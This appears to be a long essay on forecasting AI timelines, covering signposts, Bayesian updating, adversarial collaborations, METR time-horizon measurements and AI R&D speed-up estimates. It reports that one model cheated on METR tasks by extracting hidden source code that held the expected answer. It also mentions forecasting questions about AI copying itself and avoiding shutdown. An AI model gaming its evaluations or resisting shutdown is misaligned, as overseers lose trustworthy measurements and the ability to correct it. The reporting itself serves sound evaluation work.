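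This works much less well for distant events, because money tied up in a contract cannot earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a trader gives an event an 80% chance, could earn 4% a year on her savings, and receives no interest from the market. If the contract settles in 14 years, a dollar paid then is worth only 1.04⁻¹⁴ dollars, or 58 cents, to her now. She will bet on the event only if the contract costs less than 0.8 × 58, or 46 cents. Betting against it means paying the rest of the dollar for a 20% chance of winning, which is worth 0.2 × 58, or 12 cents, to her now, so she will do it only if the price is above 88 cents. Between 46 and 88 cents she has no reason to trade, so the price may stay wrong. For a contract that settles in one year, the range is only 77 to 81 cents.

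A market that pays interest on stakes removes much of this problem. Play-money markets avoid it, but their traders have less to lose. Bets on transformative AI have a further problem, because a trader who expects it to make everyone rich, or to cause a catastrophe, may not value a payout that arrives afterwards. She might therefore refuse to bet on its arrival by 2035 even if she thinks it likely.

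### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so forecasters might want to ask many models and average their answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, tested how much independent opinion this would provide. He gave 241 models from 33 developers a question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, word for word, about the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The question is about risk rather than dates, but it allows the models' answers to be compared directly with people's.

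| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number answering | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models agreed with each other far more closely than the researchers did, and models released since March 2026 agreed even more closely. Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models learned from overlapping text, which may include the survey's published results, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. A planner who averaged the models' answers with AI Impacts' survey might therefore count the survey twice. More expensive models gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, so the models are not all repeating one number. But price is only a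 rough guide to capability, and Kauk used a single English prompt.

AI forecasters are easier to judge on questions with known answers. Dominus found that, as of August 2026, none on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the market prices it could see. Market prices are hard to beat because they already combine many people's information. A system that only matched them would still be useful where no market exists. Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a tournament where people and AI systems can compete on questions that resolve within a few months. Winning it would show that a system can find current information quickly, estimate how often similar events happen, and avoid overreacting to news.

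Those skills may contribute little to a forecast for 2045. Over three months, a forecaster can often do well by assuming that most things will stay as they are, but the difficulty of a long-range AI forecast is deciding which trends will break. Developers also can't easily test a model on old long-range questions. The training data of a 2026 model covers what happened between 2006 and 2026, and hiding later web pages from the model's search tool doesn't remove that information. A valid test would require a model trained only on text from before 2006, which would lack much of the text that makes current models capable. Until such tests exist, an AI system's date for AGI deserves about as much trust as the arguments it gives for that date.

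### When two groups disagree

AI Impacts' 2042 and the panel's 2050 are forecasts of different milestones, so a planner should compare the definitions before averaging the dates to get 2046. AI Impacts asked when AI could do every task, including physical ones, at a lower cost than human labour. The panel's AGI only has to do non-physical work, and may cost five times as much as a person. AI Impacts' milestone is harder in both respects and so ought to come later, but its date is earlier. Matching the definitions would therefore widen the disagreement.

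AI Impacts' 2042 and the panel's 2050 differ partly because the questions set different conditions. AI Impacts asked when its milestone would be feasible if science continued undisturbed, whereas the panel's AGI must be commercially available and most panelists must agree that it exists. The panel's 2050 also assumes that this happens before 2100, and without that assumption its median is closer to 2057. AI Impacts surveyed conference authors, who replied to an email at the end of 2024, while the panel's invited experts answered in spring 2026, after more than a year of further progress. When AI Impacts asked its own respondents about occupations instead, they gave 2098, a shift seven times as large as the difference between 2042 and 2050. Because the two milestones are different, an average of 2046 would not be a forecast of either.

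A planner learns more by finding a narrow question that both groups have answered. The hypothetical team and the panel both forecast METR's horizons at 80% success. The team assumed a horizon of 4 hours at the start of 2027 and a doubling time of 5 months, so it expects 8 hours by about June 2027. The panel's median superforecaster expected 8 hours in 2028, and its median expert in 2030. Before the team averages its date for month-long tasks with other forecasts, it should find out why the experts expect a single doubling to take so much longer. It could also wait, since by the end of 2027 it will know whether its own assumption has failed.

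## Choosing signposts and deciding in advance how to update

A *signpost* is an observable event, named in advance, that would shift belief towards one future or another. For the invented team, an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by the end of 2027 could serve as one. A forecaster should decide how much each possible result would shift her beliefs before she learns the actual result.

### From scenarios to signposts

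Signposts grew out of scenario planning, in which planners identify the main uncertainties, describe several futures that combine them in different ways, and prepare for each. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* warns that preparing for every scenario can be so hard that planners fail to act. Scenarios are also hard to prove wrong, because a planner who describes one future in which AI transforms the economy by 2032 and another in which progress stalls can claim some foresight whatever happens.

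Horowitz and Tetlock thought scenarios could be useful if they came with "clear diagnostic signposts", in a passage Muehlhauser quotes in his essay for MIRI. Policymakers could then tell which scenario they were moving towards, and a scenario could be shown to be wrong. Scoblic and Tetlock later proposed writing a cluster of short-range questions for each scenario. For the scenario in which progress stalls, a planner might ask whether spending on data centres will fall in 2027 and whether time horizons will take more than a year to double.

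### What makes a signpost informative

A good signpost can be observed soon enough to affect a decision, has clear wording, and is much more likely under one view than under its rival. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe a useful check on wording, the clairvoyance test, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will AI get much better at coding in 2027?" fails this test because "much better" is undefined.

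The team's mean forecast is a 55% chance that a system will master month-long tasks by the end of 2030. As its signpost, the team chooses an 80% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2027. It gives this a 90% chance if the milestone will be met in time and a 30% chance if it won't. (All these figures are invented.) Bayes' theorem says that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The old odds are 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. The signpost is three times as likely to be seen if the milestone will be met as if it won't, so seeing it raises the odds to 3.67 and the forecast to 79%. The chance of not seeing it is 10% if the milestone will be met and 70% otherwise, a ratio of one to seven, so not seeing it lowers the odds to 0.17 and the forecast to 15%.

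The overall chance of seeing the signpost is 0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 30%, or 63%. The two new forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 55%, the same as the old forecast. This average must always equal the old forecast, because if the team expected its forecast to rise on average, it should already have raised it.

For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the Brier score that a calibrated forecaster expects. The team's variance is now 0.248. After the signpost resolves, the expected variance is

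0.63 × (0.79 × 0.21) + 0.37 × (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.153,

using unrounded probabilities, a reduction of 38%. The team can compare other signposts in the same way.

| Signpost (invented figures) | Chance if milestone will be met | Chance if not | Forecast if seen | Forecast if not seen | Expected fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-hour horizon by end of 2027 | 90% | 30% | 79% | 15% | 38% |
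| Large software firm halves its hiring of programmers in 2027 | 60% | 20% | 79% | 38% | 16% |
| Milestone itself met in 2027 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 52% | 5% |
| New coding model released in 2027 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 55% | 0% |

The first two signposts have the same likelihood ratio when they occur, but the second is less informative because its absence is weaker evidence. The third would settle the question, but it probably won't happen, so the team should expect to learn little by waiting for it. The team would learn nothing from the fourth, even though newspapers would cover it.

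A signpost's value to a planner also depends on her decision. At 55%, she should pay for the precaution described earlier, which costs 40 and averts a loss of 100. If it would work equally well a year later, she could instead wait for the signpost, pay only if she sees it, and otherwise accept the remaining 15% risk. Her expected cost would be 0.63 × 40 + 0.37 × 15, or about 31, which is 9 less than paying now. For the precaution that costs 5, the signpost is worth nothing, because she should pay whether the probability is 15%, 55% or 79%.

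These results are only as reliable as the two likelihoods, and the 90% looks too high. To get from 4 hours to 16 hours within a year, the horizon has to double every six months, but the milestone requires a doubling only about every nine months. With a steady seven-month doubling time, systems would miss the signpost and still meet the milestone early in 2030. If the team lowers the 90% to 70% for this reason, missing the signpost reduces its forecast to 34% instead of 15%, and the expected reduction in variance is 16% instead of 38%.

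### When a result increases uncertainty

A signpost reduces variance on average, but one result can still increase it. Suppose a more confident forecaster gives the milestone a 90% chance. She watches for an event that has a 90% chance of occurring if the milestone will be reached and a 10% chance if it won't. Seeing the event would raise her forecast to 99%. Not seeing it would divide her nine-to-one odds by nine, lowering her forecast to 50% and raising her variance from 0.09 to 0.25.

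She should expect that unwelcome result 18% of the time. It would make her less certain, but her forecast would probably be better. If she judges a signpost by whether it made her more confident, she will be tempted to explain this result away.

### Writing down the update

Tetlock has proposed that experts who disagree should choose tests together and state in advance how much belief change each side would "owe" the other after each result. He thought the prospect of being proved wrong would lead pundits to tone down their claims before the test. In the paper on long-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues call such agreements "Bayesian reputational bets" and propose scorecards that reward people for honouring them.

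The invented team could record its likelihoods, its two new forecasts and the source that will settle the result. It also has to decide in advance whether to update the combined 55% or each member's forecast. After a missed signpost, updating the combined forecast gives 15% and updating each member's forecast gives a mean of 27%, so a team that chose the method afterwards could pick the answer it preferred.

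A single threshold wastes information, because the team would treat a 15-hour horizon the same as a 5-hour one. The team could use three bands instead.

| Longest horizon by end of 2027 (invented) | Chance if milestone will be met | Chance if not | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours or more | 90% | 30% | 79% |
| 8 to 16 hours | 8% | 35% | 22% |
| Under 8 hours | 2% | 35% | 7% |

The team also needs a rule for what to do if METR publishes nothing. METR might have run out of long tasks because systems have improved so quickly, so the team should not treat the lack of results as evidence of slow progress.

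The team should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose it had also chosen an 8-hour horizon by the end of 2027 as a signpost. Based on the figures in the table, this has a 98% chance of happening if the milestone will be met and a 65% chance if not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. But any system with a 16-hour horizon has also passed 8 hours, so once the team has seen a 16-hour horizon, the 8-hour signpost adds no evidence and the forecast should stay at 79%. Multiplying the two ratios would wrongly raise it to 85%.

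Sometimes the team will have good reason to depart from the agreed update. For example, METR might adopt a new method that immediately doubles every horizon. Having the update in writing is still useful in such cases, because anyone who wants to depart from it has to say what the team failed to anticipate.

### Asking people who disagree

Forecasters can look for signposts by asking people with opposing views what would change their minds. The best signpost for settling a disagreement is one where they disagree about how likely it is but agree about how they would update on the result. Suppose one member gives the milestone an 80% chance and another gives it 30%, but both would say 85% if the horizon reached 16 hours and 20% if it didn't. The first must therefore think the signpost is 92% likely and the second 15%, and they will give the milestone the same probability once the signpost resolves.

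If people instead share the same likelihoods, evidence can widen their disagreement. When the members at 95% and 60% both apply the team's ratio of one to seven after a missed signpost, their probabilities fall to 73% and 18%, and the gap grows from 35 percentage points to 55.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a systematic way to find signposts. They interviewed 3 superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change the estimate considerably. Interviewers usually asked for increasingly strong warning signs at three dates. A *conditional tree* is a diagram of such events that shows how much each one changes the probability of the next.

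McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues used these estimates to calculate each question's *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the result, as a share of her total uncertainty about extinction. They compared 13 of the questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The table shows the best five from each source.

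| From the interviews | Share of uncertainty removed | From the platforms | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Superalignment succeeds | 0.28% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes or free movement | 3.55% | A machine passes the Turing test in a long-running public bet | 0.27% |
| Deep-learning revenue | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
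| Developers try to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Machines match human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Limits on computing power | 0.13% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The comparison favours the interviews, because the platforms had not chosen their questions to be informative about extinction. There were also only eight raters, so one person can have a large effect on an average, and some of the forecasts were made in a minute or less.

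The best questions also removed little uncertainty. The top one, about large-scale deaths caused by AI, left about 94% of it, and most people would know without a forecasting study that such deaths would be a bad sign.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were concerned experts and eleven were sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would bring their views closer.

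Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online, summarised one another's views in moderated calls, and helped generate about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, the questions whose answers would change their forecasts most. Participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of another four. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public.

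One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of only about 5%.

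Part of the reason is that a sceptic at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance that evidence will raise her forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics did identify what Rosenberg and colleagues call red flags, events that would alarm them but that they thought very unlikely. For example, two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise the median sceptic's forecast to 1.3%, but she gave such incidents about a 0.25% chance.

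The two groups also cared about different evidence. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether leading AI safety researchers would become less worried. Such questions are poor signposts for outsiders, who would still need to find out what would change those people's minds. Commonly discussed events, such as US economic growth averaging at least 4% a year until 2030, would not have changed the median person's view in either group.

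*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests an exercise that may help when people's cruxes differ this much. A forecaster takes another person's breakdown of the problem and enters her own probabilities. She may find an event she had ignored, or find that she accepts the structure and disputes one number.

The Forecasting Research Institute could not say whether better cruxes exist, and it did not ask how participants would respond to several surprises at once. It also cannot yet check whether people will update as they predicted, because many of the questions do not resolve until 2030. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants' responses described belief updating, 24% described none, and 41% described it as complicated.

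### What carries over from risk to dates

Both projects were about catastrophe, so their lists of questions are a poor guide to timelines. Whether AI causes extinction depends on its abilities, its goals and how governments respond. The answer to a question about machines matching human intelligence could therefore be very useful for predicting when AI will automate research, even if it is of little use for predicting extinction.

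The method and the measure still apply here. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version of the value of information, which corresponds to the expected improvement in the log score. On that measure, the team's 16-hour signpost removes about 30% of the uncertainty, far more than any question in the two projects removed for a typical participant. The team invented its figures, but a large difference is plausible because its signpost measures the same ability as its milestone and resolves only three years before the deadline, whereas the projects' 2030 questions resolve seventy years before theirs.

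The collaboration gives less encouragement for more distant dates. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 (the concerned group gave 88% and the sceptics 90%). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for 2030 did not consistently reflect this difference. The concerned group gave higher probabilities of progress on questions about robotics (20% against 5%) and AI writing AI (10% against 2%), but the sceptics gave higher ones on AI coding (70% against 65%) and solving new mathematical problems (20% against 10%).

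The two groups disagreed more about whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070 than about any of these, with the concerned group giving it a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. This was also the most informative question for the concerned group, but they might have to wait until 2070 for the answer. Forecasters often have to choose between a signpost that resolves soon and one that would settle the argument.

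To apply the method to a date, a forecaster can state two whole distributions, one for each answer to the signpost question, in a format that Metaculus offers. At every date, the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, must equal her present forecast. Suppose she thinks the milestone has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035 and the signpost is 63% likely, and she would raise the 70% to 90% if she saw the signpost. Her forecast without the signpost must then be (70 − 0.63 × 90)/0.37, or 36%. If that seems too low, at least one of her other figures is wrong.

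### Capabilities that other capabilities depend on

Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed looking for early warning signs, which they call "canaries" after the birds miners used to detect gas. Experts list the capabilities that AI might need to reach a milestone and draw an arrow from each one to those that depend on it. A capability with many outgoing arrows is a candidate canary, because progress on it could make several others possible soon afterwards.

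The invented team could draw such a map for month-long programming tasks. A system might have to notice its own mistakes before it can test its work reliably, revise a plan, or recover from a wrong decision made two weeks earlier. If so, a test of whether the system notices its mistakes deserves more attention than a test of how quickly it writes short programs. Asking for the arrows separately can also show why two people disagree. They may expect the same capability at the same time but differ over what it would make possible.

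The direction of an arrow affects how a forecaster should update. If the milestone requires a capability, the absence of that capability shortly before the deadline is strong evidence that the milestone will be late. The capability's arrival may be much weaker evidence that the milestone will be on time, because the system could still lack everything else on the map. Arrows can also be wrong. Experts may believe that one ability requires another because it does in people, and engineers may then build the first without the second.

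### Good's chess signpost

The statistician I. J. Good made the standard mistake of this kind in 1976 when, according to MIRI's essay, he claimed that machine ultra-intelligence would be very close once a program could play chess as well as a grandmaster. By 1997 IBM's Deep Blue was playing at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and nothing close to ultra-intelligence had followed. Good was wrong about what a strong chess program would mean, though his signpost was an excellent forecasting question. Chess ratings are public, the wording was reasonably clear, and progress was regular enough that simple extrapolation gave almost exactly the right year for a machine to beat the champion.

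Muehlhauser asks how obvious the error would have been in 1976. Good had some reason for his view, because every grandmaster he knew of could also learn a language and run a household, and nobody had built a machine that played at that level without such abilities. Chess players also talk about plans and judgement, which sound like general intelligence.

But chess has fixed rules and a small board, and a computer can list every legal move. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon had described how a program could search possible moves and score the resulting positions. Good could therefore have asked how likely a grandmaster program would be if ultra-intelligence were still far away.

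Suppose he had started with a 10% chance that ultra-intelligence was close. To reach 90% after seeing a grandmaster program, he would have needed a likelihood ratio of 81. Even if such a program was certain to exist when ultra-intelligence was close, its chance of existing otherwise could have been at most 1.2%. If that chance was 30%, the program would have raised his forecast only to 27%. He could not have known in 1976 that search would be enough to beat the world champion, but he had too little evidence to put the chance of that as low as about 1%.

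The invented team should likewise question its 30% estimate of the chance that systems will reach a 16-hour horizon by the end of 2027 even if the milestone won't be met in time. Systems might reach it because test tasks are tidier than real projects, or because developers train on similar tasks. If the team decides that 60% is more realistic, seeing the signpost should raise its forecast to 65% instead of 79%.

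## Signposts now being watched

The invented team's best signpost was an 80% time horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2027. It is useful only if someone can measure a horizon that long, and during 2026 METR's tests came close to the limit of what they can measure. Forecasters also watch hard benchmarks, estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research, and how closely events follow the *AI 2027* scenario, though each of these has its own problems.

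### METR's time horizons

To measure a time horizon, METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt its tasks, then averages their successful times. It runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the system's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

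where *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, so it is always shorter. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can work alone for two hours, or has an even chance at every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because software can score them and they need no knowledge of earlier work. When METR scored the work as a whole instead of using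 automatic tests, it found that AI performance dropped substantially.

In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the 50% horizon, each for a different starting year. METR considers the 50% and 80% trends very similar, so the team can apply all three to the 5.4 doublings it needs from the start of 2027.

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Team's milestone (invented) |
|---|---|---|
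| 2019 | 196 days | November 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 days | December 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | April 2028 |

Later estimates of the doubling time, such as the 4 to 4.5 months that AI Futures Project adopted in April, are closer to the middle row. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period, and METR calculated it before correcting a statistical mistake in March. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, and earlier models' by less, so it also slowed the measured growth. All three dates come before the team's deadline at the end of 2030, so whether the trend continues matters more to the team than which doubling time is right.

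Some of the past growth in AI time horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in early 2025, so most of the growth between them fell within this easier range. Later growth was beyond that range, but few tasks measure it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading systems' horizons lay between one and four hours in 2025, and that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length.

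Longer tasks are scarcer still. METR's January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The team's signpost, an 80% horizon of 16 hours, is well past that limit, because it would correspond to a 50% horizon of at least 80 hours if the ratio between Mythos Preview's two horizons held.

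In June, METR (2026) also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon depends on how METR scores attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
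| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is about 18 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. METR concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable judgement, but because METR used the trend to help interpret the measurement, the measurement provides little independent evidence about the trend.

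In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Epoch AI had found that the acceleration it measured was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers during training.

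Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. This evidence is important because the milestones that matter concern real work. However, employees may give better models harder tasks, which would hold down success rates even as the models improved. OpenAI could check this by running each new model on a fixed set of past assignments.

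### A mathematics benchmark used up in fourteen months

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best systems.

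The two scores come from different problem sets. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath with 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original 50 Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best system in 2025 would have solved about 9% of the 29 sound problems instead of 5% of the whole set, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

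A score of 90%, which a forecaster in 2025 might have chosen as a sign that AI was about to take over research, was much weaker evidence about research as a whole than about mathematics. Two months after models reached it, METR's staff still could not use any of the evaluations that models had designed for them. Choosing a useful evaluation is a different skill from solving a problem with one checkable answer, and recent training methods are much better suited to the second. Anyone who had expected slow progress in mathematics should still have changed their mind.

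A saturated benchmark also cannot measure further improvement, and building a harder one can take a lot of work. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, for example, would take 3,200 hours. The team should therefore choose its next signpost before systems pass the present one. Otherwise it may pick a replacement because current systems do badly on it.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

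A direct sign of automated research is the share of research that AI already does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The 26% figure is consistent with this. If AI took over 26% of the work completely and left the rest unchanged, the same staff would work 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The speed-up could be smaller if experiments had to wait for computing power, or larger if AI also helped with the work that people led.

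*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the risk report as less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of 1.97, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. When a signpost is a single threshold and the estimate is this close to it, the choice between writing "not yet" and "about two" can affect readers more than the measurement does.

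METR reviewed the risk report as part of an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic. In November it concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) shows how much the figure depended on the analysis.

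| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate compared with earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for the same acceleration, and that METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models. METR also warned that the earlier period might have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. The index may also exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

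METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the total acceleration is 1.9, the part due to AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. With METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

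Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. METR's estimate is more credible than a company's description of itself, but a forecaster who uses the estimate is trusting METR's judgement as well as the data.

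### Grading *AI 2027*

A detailed scenario can serve as a set of signposts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events and put quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions seemed to be on schedule.

A pace of 1 means that something happened on time, and 0.5 means that it progressed half as fast as predicted. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI did so by October, taking six months instead of two, a pace of roughly a third. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion,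 slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

The group averaged such results within categories and then across them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The group preferred categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, while most of its uncertainty was about what AI could do with that power. That is a good reason, but the choice has a large effect on the date. In the scenario, AI starts to take over AI research around January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months and happen in December 2027. At 58% it would happen in April 2028, and at 84% in May 2027.

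The percentage also obscures disagreement about what the scenario predicted. METR's 80% horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the path it originally published, which contained an error. Even a pace of 1.04 is little evidence of whether horizons will follow the steep part of the curve. The central path reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching that from the 3 hours 6 minutes METR reported in May would require more than five doublings in under eight months.

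Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised the estimate to about 75% in a July note, and in August the group gave a range of roughly 70 to 90%. By then the group had dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. Part of the increase may therefore come from removing the failed SWE-bench prediction rather than from faster progress.

After METR's November report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised the assessment again. It estimated that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. In February the group had graded AI's contribution to software research as behind schedule. A single average would combine this lead with delays elsewhere, even though the scenario depends much more on this acceleration than on a company's stock-market value.

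### Whether forecasters moved

The AI Futures forecasters had brought their dates forward in April and, slightly, in August. In November they all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest date, had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029.

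They had good reason to update their date, because even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They checked the new date with several simple extrapolations, which ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these use Anthropic's own reports about its staff or its index, so the extrapolations are not independent confirmations. The size of the update also depends heavily on the 1.7 figure. If the true speed-up were 1.24, from the low end of METR's range, they would have had much less reason to change the date.

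Other readers reacted less strongly. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them should have updated months earlier, when the companies described their own progress.

Expert forecasters have been surprised in the same direction. The LEAP panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

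Metaculus forecasts seem to have moved the other way. In August 2025, the median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was April 2027. By July 2026, it was August 2028, a delay of 16 months. Both forecasts predate METR's November report, so they don't reflect users' reactions to it.

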